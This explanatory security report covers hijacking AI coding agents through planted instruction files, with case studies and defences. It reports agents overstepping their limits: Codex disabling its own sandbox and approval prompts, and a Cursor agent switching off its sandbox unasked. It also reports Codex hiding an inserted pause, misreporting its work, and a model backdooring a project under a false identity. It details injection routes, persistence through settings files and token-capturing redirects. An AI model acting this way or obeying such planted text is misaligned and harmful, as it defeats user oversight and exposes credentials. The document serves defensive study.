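# Taking over an AI agent through a delivered file: attacks and defences

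## How an AI agent is controlled, and what taking it over means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output becomes actions such as editing a file, running a program or sending a message. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programmers. OpenClaw, from the OpenClaw Foundation, works for its user over long periods.

Agents read many files. Most hold material for the task, such as source code or correspondence, but a few hold standing instructions for the agent. The model takes in both as text, so someone who gets an agent to read a file may be able to decide what the agent does next. Security researchers call this basic attack indirect prompt injection. If the agent copies the attacker's instructions into its own standing instructions, it may follow them again in later sessions. An agent has been taken over when an outsider, rather than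 the user, decides what it pursues or does, whether for one action, one session or longer.

### The parts of an agent

On its own, the model can only take in text and produce text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, carries out the actions it requests and enforces the limits the user has set. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, uses "agent" for the decision loop that the model drives and "harness" for the scaffold that supplies context, tools and execution, though he says he mixes the two terms for simplicity. In Anthropic's product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

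A tool is an action that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a user asking the agent to fix some failing tests. The model has the harness run the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Each result is added to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step based on everything collected so far. This feedback makes agents useful, but it also gives attackers a chance to influence what the agent does, because its edits depend on text it has just read, which the user may not have written.

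Engineers call the collected input the context window. It is the working memory of a single session and holds the conversation, file contents, command output and any instructions the harness has loaded. When it fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can leave out details from early in the session.

Permissions determine which actions the harness carries out without asking. A Claude Code user can have the harness ask before every file edit and command, allow edits without asking, or limit the agent to proposing a plan. In "auto" mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a second model reviews most actions in the user's place. Separate rules refine the mode for particular tools. The harness checks a request against the "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match. A sandbox adds another layer of control by using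 the operating system to limit the files and network addresses that a command can reach.

### What the harness loads when a session starts

An agent starts every new session with an empty context window, so anything it knows from earlier work must come from a file. The files that shape its later behaviour are its control files. They include instruction files, settings, the agent's own memory notes, and skills, which are installable packages of instructions that give an agent a new ability.

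When a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder, the harness first supplies the system prompt, which contains Anthropic's core instructions on behaviour and tool use and which the user never sees, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. The harness then adds the instruction files, named CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four scopes for these files: the whole organisation, one user, one project, and one user within one project. The harness joins all the files it finds, from the broadest scope to the most specific, and none replaces another. If the project has no CLAUDE.md, recent versions read AGENTS.md, a similar file that other coding agents also use. The harness also loads the start of MEMORY.md, which is the index of the agent's own notes, and a short description of each available skill.

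Other files enter the context window later, if at all. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder enters when the agent works on a file in that subfolder. The longer notes behind MEMORY.md enter only if the model opens them.

| Control file in Claude Code | When its text reaches the model | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide CLAUDE.md | Start of every session | The IT department |
| Personal CLAUDE.md | Start of every session | The user |
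| Project CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Start of every session in that project | The project's contributors, or the agent on request |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | When the agent works on a file there | The project's contributors, or the agent on request |
| MEMORY.md | Start of every session in that project (first 200 lines or 25 KB) | The agent |
| Longer memory notes | When the model opens them | The agent |
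| Skill | Description at the start, full text on use | The skill's author |
| Settings | The harness applies them directly | The user, the organisation or the project |

Codex similarly combines instruction files before it does any work. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex starts with one file from the user's home folder, then adds at most one per folder, from the top of the project down to the folder where the user is working. The combined text has a default limit of 32 KiB. Codex repeats this process on every run, so a changed file takes effect at the next start. OpenAI's *Customization* lists memories and skills as further layers beside AGENTS.md.

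The last column of the table matters most for a takeover. A project's instruction file travels with the project, so anyone who can get a change into a shared repository can add to the standing instructions of every agent that opens it. Claude Code has some checks on this. It asks the user to trust a new folder before applying certain settings from it, and asks again before following links from an instruction file to files outside the project.

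The agent can also write some of the text that instructs it. Claude Code saves memory notes unprompted and adds lines to CLAUDE.md if the user asks. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out that CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and OpenClaw's counterpart, SOUL.md, all load at session start and that the agent can update all of them. They call this self-modification loop the backbone of the attack surface they study. They also distinguish files that the harness loads automatically from files that an instruction points to. The latter are less reliable for an attacker because they have an effect only if the agent follows the pointer.

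A model may not obey a file it has loaded. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and the memory notes as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads them and tries to follow them, whereas the harness enforces settings whatever the model does. An attacker's line in an instruction file may therefore fail. Likewise, a user who writes "never send files outside the company" in CLAUDE.md is making a request that the model may not follow. After Claude Code summarises a full context window, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but instructions that the user only typed in the chat may be lost. A planted line in that file could therefore outlast a correction in the chat.

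### The decisions that a takeover would seize

Psychologists use the term "executive functions" for a person's abilities to hold a goal, plan and restrain impulses. The term is useful for an AI agent only if it refers to parts that somebody can inspect. The five main parts are the agent's goal, its plan, its choice of tools, its permissions and its standing instructions.

Some of these are easy to check. Permissions sit in settings files that a person can read, and both Claude Code and Codex can show which instruction files they have loaded. Claude Code also writes each message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, so the user can see which tools it chose. A user can require a written plan before the agent edits anything. The goal is harder to check because nobody can observe it directly. An observer has to compare what the agent did with what the user asked for,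 and a finished task proves little, since an agent can complete the user's job and also do something for an outsider.

An attacker also needs different things to change each of these parts. The model derives the goal, the plan and the choice of tools from its context window, so text in that window can be enough to change them. Permissions are code and data in the harness. Text in the window cannot change them directly, though an agent that is allowed to edit its own settings might change them for an attacker. To change the standing instructions, someone has to write to a file, and the harness then delivers the new text from that point on without the attacker doing anything more.

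### Instructions and data in one stream

The idea that a document could steer a model against its user dates from early 2023. Earlier work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered text supplied by someone else. They observed that a model receives the web pages, emails or files it retrieves in the same form as its instructions, so an attacker can place instructions where the model is likely to retrieve them. They named this indirect prompt injection.

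To test the idea, the researchers built mock applications on OpenAI's GPT-4 and an older model, with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a simple memory. They supplied all the content, and nothing touched a real system. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in the code of web pages on their own machine, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The injected instructions steered the models, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed a known attack phrase, but it acted on such text when it came from a web page. The attack on Copilot was much weaker and lost most of its effect inside larger programs. These are worked examples on models from 2023 and don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

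A delivered file can take over an AI agent because the language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. That sequence includes the system prompt, the user request, instruction files and downloaded documents. The harness can mark where each part begins, and training can teach the model to give some parts more weight, but nothing in the model itself forces it to treat a passage only as information.

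Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's entry into a command written in SQL, the standard database language, an attacker can craft an entry that runs as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the entry separately so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. It can lead people to expect the same cure for prompt injection.

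He reasons that a database engine handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Detecting suspicious text, training models to prefer genuine instructions and marking passages as data are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. Developers who assume that language models have an equivalent of the parameterised query will build systems that are safe only if one exists.

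He proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. He therefore advises assuming that an attacker who can reach the model can reach every tool it holds, and limiting those tools with ordinary software. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model which processes a party's information should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers should have only the powers one would give a stranger.

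David C bases this argument on how models work. He writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, but does not prove that it cannot be. Models can learn some resistance. Gadgil and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex, with models from 2025 and 2026, rarely followed instructions in untrusted outside content to overwrite their own memory files, but could still act on malicious instructions already in those files. So current models do give different weight to different sources, but this learned preference can fail in a way that a parameterised query does not. The NCSC argument also concerns only the model, and does not rule out separating instructions from data in the software around it.

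Greshake and colleagues compare processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which seems to be the habit of thought that David C warns about. The two positions are compatible because the comparison describes well what an injected instruction can do, but misleads people who are looking for a fix.

Indirect prompt injection can be confused with jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get around the restrictions set by the model's maker, typically with a fictional scenario in which they do not apply. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have had an account with the service. The two techniques can be combined. Greshake and colleagues, for example, used jailbreak wording inside an injected text to make Bing Chat give false summaries.

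Ordinary malware is program code that runs on the victim's computer whether or not a model is present, and security software can scan for it. An injected instruction is prose that does nothing until a model reads it, so a scanner for malicious code may have nothing to detect. An attack can use both. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by the network company Cisco in which a malicious software package planted instructions in Claude Code's memory files, and the model then acted on them. Anthropic has since closed that route.

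### Four degrees of takeover

How long an injection lasts depends on where its text ends up. Gadgil and colleagues borrow a distinction from web security, between reflected and stored cross-site scripting. In both forms, an attacker gets a script into a page from a trusted website, and the visitor's browser runs it. In the reflected form, the script travels inside a request, for example in a link that the victim clicks, and the website includes it in that one response. In the stored form, the website saves the script, perhaps as part of a comment, and serves it to everyone who later opens the page. A poisoned web page that an agent reads during one task resembles the reflected form. An instruction that reaches a memory file or an instruction file resembles the stored form, because it acts again whenever a session loads the file.

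Takeovers come in four degrees and can reach beyond one agent's memory. Greshake and colleagues produced an early example of each degree in 2023.

| Degree | What the outsider decides | What the attack needs | Example from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A single output or tool call | Text in the context window | A comment in a software package changed a code suggestion |
| One session | The goal, until the session ends | Text that keeps its effect from turn to turn | Bing Chat kept trying to learn the user's real name |
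| Later sessions | Behaviour after a restart | A write to something that later sessions read | A mock assistant saved the injection in its memory |
| Other agents | Behaviour of agents that the outsider never reached | A channel from one agent's output to another's input | A mock email assistant forwarded the injection to contacts |

In the example for later sessions, the injection led the model to store part of the attack text in its memory. After the researchers reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. The model then read the stored text and followed the attacker's instructions again, though the effect was only a harmless pirate accent. This attack depended on the user's question, but an attack in a file that the harness loads at every start does not.

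The degrees measure a takeover's reach and duration, not its harm. One action that sends out a password can do more damage than months of slightly altered behaviour. An attacker also does not need a different method for each degree. If the one action he obtains is a write to a control file, that action takes him from the first degree to the third.

Official catalogues of attacks name parts of this range. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released one for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, with Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) first. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this class as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path, which fits the first two degrees. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) corresponds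 roughly to the third. OWASP's examples are EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data, and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, comes closest to describing the rewriting of control files. Its technique AML.T0081, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, covers changes to an agent's configuration files that outlast a single agent and affect every agent sharing the configuration. One altered file can thus produce the third and fourth degrees together. The technique also covers switching off the settings that require a human to approve harmful actions, so an attacker who first controls an agent's instructions may then gain control of its permissions.

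## An AI bot that replaced another agent's instruction file

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw tried to take over an AI agent by replacing its instruction file. The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", an Anthropic model. Its target was Claude Code, which reviewed proposed changes to a project called ambient-code/platform. The account proposed a change that replaced the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, with its own version. The reviewing agent loaded the new file, but the model refused to follow it, and refused again when the attacker tried a subtler version.

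The two main accounts are *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for StepSecurity, and *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), written for Pillar Security. Both companies are security firms, and both posts advertise the firms' own products, which the firms say would have caught the attacks. The logs quoted in the posts therefore deserve more weight than the claims about what the campaign means for the industry.

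### How an outsider's file became the project's instructions

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub. They make a copy, called a fork, edit it, and open a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge the edits. Many projects run a workflow, an automated job on a temporary machine, on each pull request. The workflow might run tests or, as at ambient-code, start an AI agent to review the change.

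When an outsider opens a pull request, GitHub normally gives the workflow read-only access and withholds the project's secrets, such as passwords for other services. With the `pull_request_target` trigger, the workflow can have both secrets and write access. GitHub says in its documentation that this is safe by default because the job uses only files from the project's own main branch. It becomes risky when the workflow's author overrides that default and fetches the outsider's files.

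Ambient-code's workflow downloaded the fork, including the attacker's CLAUDE.md, and ran Claude Code on that copy. The harness does not check who wrote an instruction file, so it loaded the attacker's text as the project's own. The workflow's prompt also told the model to read CLAUDE.md as the master project instructions. Proposing the change was enough to get the file loaded, even if no maintainer accepted it.

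Ambient-code had also switched off a check on who could start the agent, so any GitHub user could trigger it. Claude Code Action, Anthropic's package for running Claude Code in GitHub workflows, normally responds only to people with write access to the project. The log of the first attempt contains a security warning about the disabled check, but the job continued.

Sharma lists four choices that departed from Anthropic's documentation.

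| Choice | Anthropic's documentation | Ambient-code's workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | `pull_request` in the examples | `pull_request_target` |
| Access to the project's code | Read only | Read and write |
| Who can start the agent | People with write access | Any GitHub user |
| Files on the machine | No recommendation to fetch the fork | The fork, including its CLAUDE.md |

He slightly overstates the case when he writes that every one of these choices contradicts the official recommendations. On the action's *Security* page, Anthropic did call opening the agent to everyone "a significant security risk", and reserved the setting for workflows with extremely limited permissions. But the page had no warning about fetching an outsider's files under this trigger. Anthropic has since added one, which tells users not to put an untrusted version of the project in the folder where the agent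 starts.

Anthropic also changed the software. According to *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, version 1.0.74 of the action discards certain settings files from a pull request and restores the project's own versions before Claude starts. A later change did the same for the CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder. In April 2026, the contributor mahangu (2026) pointed out that CLAUDE.md files in subfolders were still unprotected and proposed a fix.

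### The two attempts

The first pull request arrived shortly before 05:27 UTC on 28 February. It replaced 109 lines of project documentation with friendly, casual instructions for Claude to add a notice to the README file, save that change to the project without permission, and post a comment approving the pull request. The attacker also left a comment asking Claude for a review, which triggered a second workflow. Twelve minutes after the first attempt, the account tried again with a pull request that presented its instructions as the project's ordinary review policy.

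The reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened its first review with a security warning and called the file a "textbook AI agent supply-chain attack", meaning one that reaches its victims through software they already rely on. GitHub's job summary preserved the model's reasoning from the second attempt. The harness loaded the attacker's CLAUDE.md and then five legitimate context files. After reading the pull request's list of changes, the model noted that the CLAUDE.md in its context was the malicious version and decided to post an honest review instead. It advised the maintainers to close both pull requests and to require their approval for any future change to CLAUDE.md. The project later disabled the workflow.

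The two firms give different timings, apparently because they measured different things. Cohen writes that Claude detected the first injection within 82 seconds, but gives no timing for the second attempt. Sharma reports that the whole second review took 89 seconds and 14 tool calls and cost $0.39, and gives no timing for the first.

### The limits on the agent's tools

The model's refusal was one barrier, and the other was a tool allowlist, a list of the only commands the harness will run for the model. According to Sharma, Claude could read pull requests, comment on them and list the project's open issues, but could not write files or save changes to the project. Even if the model had obeyed, the harness should have blocked the README edit and the attempt to save it.

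The allowlist would have limited a successful takeover to misleading comments, but it would not have blocked the false approval, because commenting was on the list. Of the three requests, the false approval may have been the most useful to the attacker. A maintainer who believed it might have merged the pull request, which would have made the attacker's CLAUDE.md the project's real one. Every later Claude Code session in the project would then have loaded that file, as Claude pointed out in its first review.

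Sharma credits the allowlist with providing a second layer of protection, but also writes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the campaign. The attack never tested the allowlist because the model didn't try any of the forbidden actions.

### How much the refusals prove

The refusals show that a model can load an attacker's instruction file and still decline to follow it. They are weak evidence of how often it would decline, because an attack that works half the time will still fail twice in a row in one case out of four.

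The task also helped Claude, because reviewing a pull request let it see what the attacker had removed from CLAUDE.md and what the attacker had added. An agent that opens a folder to write code sees only the current file. That situation is closer to Gadgil and colleagues' tests, in which poisoned memory files misled models. The attacker's requests also stood out, since a code reviewer has no ordinary reason to edit the README or approve a change on command.

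Claude refused two more injections at Datadog, a monitoring company that the same account had attacked a day earlier. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, describes the attack. The account opened two issues, which are public reports that anyone can file, in the repository of Datadog's main product. A workflow using Claude Code Action sorted incoming issues by team. The first issue contained instructions for Claude to relabel every open issue, and the second contained instructions to edit the file that assigns reviewers. Both also included a request for a short story about hackerbot-claw. The attacker had evidently read Datadog's prompt, because the injected text referred to specific safeguards in it. Claude ignored both injections and sorted the issues as usual. In one case it said it was doing so "per instructions", so Datadog's prompt may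 be partly responsible for the refusal.

Four refusals are a small number, and attackers can keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for how often at least one injection succeeds in a series of attempts: 21.7% over 100 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, 40.7% over 100 for the older Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% over only ten for the smaller Haiku 4.5. If the attempts on Opus 4.6 were independent, about one in 400 would succeed. At that rate, two failed attempts would be unsurprising, as would an eventual success if the attacker automated the attempts.

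Other attacks on the same action have worked. Microsoft (2026) built a test workflow and got Claude to read out a secret key by injecting text that presented the request as routine compliance work. The key was exposed because the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox that contained the agent's commands. Anthropic blocked this method in May 2026. Microsoft started the research after seeing injection attempts in public projects that used agents from several vendors.

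Attackers did compromise the coding agent Cline through the same kind of workflow that Datadog used. Tenki, which sells a competing code reviewer, reports that an injection in an issue's title let them steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. They released an unauthorised version, available for less than eight hours, that installed another, harmless AI agent on users' machines. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* dates the release to 17 February and traces it to an issue opened on 27 January. Sonnet 4.6 has also failed in other settings. The AI Now Institute later demonstrated an attack that took control of Claude Code running that model.

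### The rest of the campaign

In its other attacks, hackerbot-claw mostly used conventional exploits against workflows that ran an outsider's code, or treated an outsider's text as a command, while holding the project's credentials. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, where the attacker stole an access token, made the project private and deleted years of releases. Published totals for the campaign differ. A summary of Cohen's full report lists 14 pull requests to six projects in about 37 hours. Sharma adds a seventh project, RustPython, which the account attacked with two more pull requests on 2 March. This is consistent with the 16 pull requests that Hamsen and colleagues found in GitHub's activity log. Sharma's post is inconsistent about the number of successful break-ins, giving it as four, five and six in different passages. Cohen's summary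 confirms that the attacker ran code at three projects. Datadog confirmed a fourth case, in its scanner for configuration files, but its protections limited the attacker to a harmless change on a side branch. The evidence from Microsoft's project is suggestive but incomplete, and the attack code failed partway at RustPython.

### Was the attacker an AI?

Sharma calls hackerbot-claw an autonomous bot, and Robinson (2026) describes an "autonomous attack campaign" in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory on an Open Source Security Foundation mailing list. According to its own profile, the account worked through an index of 47 vulnerability patterns, and scanned for weak projects, checked them and exploited them without help. GitHub has since removed the account (InfoQ, 2026).

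Cohen writes in his summary that the agent very probably operated autonomously, but he concludes that a human operator was using a language model as an "execution layer". In this account, the person picked the targets and made the strategic decisions, while the model wrote the attack code, opened the pull requests and handled quick retries.

His evidence for automation is mainly speed. In one case the account uploaded its first change 11 seconds after making a fork, and it repeated some probes about every 59 seconds. His evidence that a person was involved comes largely from the account's profile page, which published a scoreboard of its attacks. Someone started ten of the 69 runs of the workflow behind that page by hand, in four sessions at hours that would suit a person in the Americas. About half an hour after the theft at Trivy, the account cut its profile updates from every 30 minutes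 to every five hours, which looks like someone trying to attract less attention.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. An ordinary script can work at that speed, and Cohen thinks the attacker prepared the 11-second upload in advance. The manual runs suggest somebody maintained the profile page, but they don't show who or what wrote the replacement CLAUDE.md. The profile is the only source for the claim that the bot was running on Opus 4.5. Cohen's explanation, that a human strategist worked with an AI assistant, seems the best fit, but confidence in it is low.

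The difference hardly mattered for ambient-code, since the harness would have loaded the same file whoever wrote it. It matters more when asking whether one AI system can take over another without human direction, and the campaign is weak evidence on that question.

The attacker also targeted developers' own agents. It used credentials stolen from Trivy to publish a tampered version of Trivy's extension for a popular code editor. When a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five different AI coding agents in the background, with their approval prompts switched off, and told them to collect and send out passwords and keys. The malicious text arrived as the agent's main prompt, so the model had less evidence that it came from an outsider. The extension was available for at least 24 hours, but Cohen found no confirmed victims and could not explain why.

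Evidence of AI systems attacking other AI systems in the wild is therefore limited to four refused injections and one extension with no known victims, all from a single campaign whose attacker may have been largely human. Researchers have gone further in experiments, automating the production of poisoned skills and making agents infect one another. There is a clearer example of an AI attacker, though its target was not another agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to plant a back door in the project, and used a false identity to vouch for itself when challenged.

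## Instruction files planted in the folder where an agent works

The agent at ambient-code was reviewing a proposed change, so it could see the attacker's changes to CLAUDE.md. An agent that starts ordinary work in a folder isn't shown such changes. The harness loads whatever instruction file is there and passes it to the model as standing instructions. An attacker who can put a file in that folder can therefore instruct the agent through a channel its makers intended it to follow. In October 2026 a security firm reported finding such a file on a customer's computer. Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA had earlier shown that a software package can write one while an agent is at work.

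### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, begins with an alert from the software the firm sells to monitor AI agents. The software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. None of the package's code ran. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the computer's Downloads folder, where it had started its session.

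The attacker wrote the file for Codex and made it look like a dull, 13 KB set of engineering guidelines. According to VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), a passage near the end presented installing the package as setting up tools before the user's task. The length and tone mattered because Codex refuses a short request to install the package, the researchers say in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

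A web page can make a browser save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and can set the file's name and contents. Operating systems guard against the most obvious abuse of this by requiring the user's approval before running a program from the internet. That check doesn't apply to text files, and it didn't need to until people began starting agents in the folder.

David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and received a harmless AGENTS.md. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files by default without asking but show a notification, while Brave asked for approval. The download is less silent than Forever suggests, though a user could easily overlook the notification or not know what the file is for.

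The user must then start an agent in Downloads, perhaps to tidy the folder or to work on something that has just arrived. According to Help Net Security, Codex ignores an AGENTS.md in an untrusted folder, but Downloads is already trusted if the user has worked there before. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Claude Code reads AGENTS.md in the starting folder and in every folder above it, unless a CLAUDE.md is present there. A file in Downloads can therefore affect a session started in a subfolder, and the user's personal CLAUDE.md does not prevent this.

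Forever says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on customers' machines. These figures come from Forever's own monitoring, and nobody has checked them independently. A customer is presumably a company, so it might be counted even if only one employee did this once. Forever's summary for managers also uses "half" for the broader share of companies where employees run these assistants at all.

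About a quarter of the agent sessions that Forever monitors open a real browser. An agent browsing on its own could visit the page that drops the file while nobody is at the screen to see the notification. A later session could then load the file.

Nobody knows how the customer's file arrived. Forever says in its post's subtitle that attackers are dropping instructions into Downloads folders from the web, but it has shown only that this route works. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes delivery through the browser as the researchers' assumption. The user might also have unpacked the file from an archive, or another program might have written it.

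David notes that the package's malware campaign targets Windows, yet the planted file started the installation through a part of macOS. Whoever wrote the file may have had no connection to the package's makers, and it is unclear what the package would have done on a Mac. Forever's find is good evidence that someone wrote a working attack on Codex and that it reached a real machine, but it is poor evidence of an organised campaign.

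### How the change reached later sessions

When a user opens Codex in the folder and gives it any task, Codex loads the planted AGENTS.md and, before starting the task, adds an entry to its own settings file. The entry registers a tool server (a separate program that gives an agent extra tools) under a name that suggests ordinary project tools. The harness starts registered servers automatically, and the command that starts this one installs the malicious package.

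That settings file applies to the whole computer, so every later Codex session loads the entry and runs the attacker's command, whatever project the user opens. The model has to follow the attacker's instruction only once. After that, the harness applies the entry without involving the model, so a more cautious model in the next session would make no difference. Deleting the AGENTS.md doesn't help either, because the entry remains in the settings file until somebody removes it.

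Codex's sandbox blocked the network access that the installation needed, so Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval prompts turned off. David writes that the planted file contained the instruction to do this, but KIberblick quotes Forever as calling the option that turned them off "a flag the model wrote itself". Both accounts could be true if the model wrote the command in order to follow the instruction.

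Better resistance to planted instructions would have prevented the escape if the model was only obeying the file, but if it was improvising to finish a job, it might do the same for an instruction that looked harmless. Weizman leans towards the second explanation in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). In the later research it describes, the sandbox of the coding tool Cursor blocked a command, and the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the attacker's page told it to. Weizman said that agents had done the same in the Downloads research, without asking permission.

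### What the tests found

Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. They also wrote their own CLAUDE.md to test whether Claude Code had the same weakness.

| Agent | Planted file | Result | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The attacker's AGENTS.md | Changed its machine-wide settings and ran the attacker's command | Over 90% |
| Claude Code | The researchers' CLAUDE.md | Redirected its traffic to the researchers' server | About 50% |
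| Claude Code | The researchers' CLAUDE.md | Ran the researchers' code within the same session | About 20% |

Most of the Codex tests used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once.

The attack on Claude Code instead redirected the requests it sends over the internet to Anthropic's model. The planted file asked the agent to change the address for these requests in the project's settings, and presented the new address as a company's internal gateway, which an employer could plausibly have. The requests then went to the researchers' server with the user's login token, a digital key that keeps the user signed in. The researchers used a captured token to access Anthropic's service as the victim, taking over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

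The next time Claude Code starts in that folder, the attacker's server can answer in place of the model and send commands for the harness to run with the sandbox off. Claude is no longer involved, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade it of anything. The researchers' file also contained an instruction for Claude Code to start a helper agent, which connected through the new address immediately. This achieved the same result without a restart in about a fifth of tests.

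News reports disagree about what the 50% figure measures. VPNLab gives it as the rate of code execution, and Clubic as the rate for the whole chain. Help Net Security quotes the researchers immediately after describing the settings change, and KIberblick also ties the figure to that change. The figure more likely refers to the settings change, which also fits better with the lower rate for code execution within a session.

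The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but the percentages do not fairly compare the two products because the attacks had different aims and texts. Neither Help Net Security nor KIberblick gives the number of trials or the model versions. "More than 90%" could mean ten successes in eleven trials, which would be compatible with a true rate of around 60%. The model version also matters because injection success rates differ widely between Anthropic's models, according to the company's own figures, which Datadog quoted.

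It is also unclear what stopped Claude Code in the other half of the tests. Claude Code normally requires a person to approve this kind of change, and the model often refuses changes that look wrong. KIberblick credits the approval prompt. If that is right, a user who lets the agent make changes without approval would lose most of the protection, though they would keep it if the model's refusals stopped the changes.

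A separate case suggests how much authority an instruction file can carry. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish article on a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, describes one person who broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code. Claude refused at first. The attacker then put instructions for penetration testing (authorised break-in tests) into CLAUDE.md, and Claude adopted them in all later sessions. Over 34 sessions, Claude ran 5,317 commands in response to his 1,088 prompts. The attacker was the user, so this was a jailbreak, and the same wording might have worked in the chat, but putting it in the file meant he had to overcome the refusal only once.

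### Whether the vendors have anything to fix

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. According to VPNLab, neither company commented on the research. Clubic notes that both advise users to start agents in the relevant project's folder and to keep approvals and the sandbox on.

The vendors' handling of Forever's other reports gives some idea of their position. The firm had found that a file in a rigged project could use the browsers built into several coding tools to read the rest of the user's disk. Anthropic declined Forever's report, pointing to the prompt that asks users whether they trust a folder, but accepted one that another firm filed a day later. By the end of October, OpenAI had not replied to a report from July. Weizman told Help Net Security that the trust prompt gives "zero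 protection", because the tools are unusable in an untrusted folder and so everyone accepts. The prompt helps even less in the Downloads case, because a user who has already trusted the folder has no reason to reconsider when a web page later adds a file to it.

Forever is right that vendors can't remove the underlying behaviour without removing instruction files, but "nothing to patch" goes too far. Vendors could make it much less harmful for an agent to obey a malicious file. Check Point found several flaws in how Claude Code handled project files, and ETN reports that they have since been fixed. One let an attacker route a developer's session through the attacker's own server and capture login details. This is almost what Forever achieved, although in Forever's test the agent made the change itself. A harness could require a person's approval for any new server address or any new entry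 in machine-wide settings, whoever writes it, though companies that use real gateways would have to accept an extra prompt. It could also apply the kind of checks to instruction files from the web that operating systems already apply to downloaded programs.

### A software package that writes AGENTS.md

Keeping agents out of Downloads does not help if the file appears in a proper project folder after work has begun. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, made this happen in Codex. The team used a dependency, a ready-made package that a program relies on. Developers routinely use packages written by strangers, and a package's code runs with whatever access the build has.

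The team wrote a tiny program that printed a greeting and used a library they had made malicious. They asked Codex to change the wording of the greeting. Codex began the task in a new, isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off.

When the build ran the library's code, the code checked whether it was running inside Codex. On an ordinary machine it would have done nothing more, so a developer who tried the package by hand would have seen nothing wrong. Inside Codex, it wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. In NVIDIA's account, the agent noticed the new file and followed it during the same task, although OpenAI's documentation describes Codex as collecting its instruction files before it starts work, which suggests that a file added later would not take effect until the next run.

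The planted instructions were written to take priority over the user's request. Codex was to add a five-minute pause at the start of the program and not mention it. Codex inserted the pause, along with a comment asking any AI that summarised the code not to mention it. The model that summarised the pull request left the pause out. The modified program that NVIDIA prints still contains the old greeting, so Codex did none of the user's task, although the instructions were to describe the pull request as if it had completed that task.

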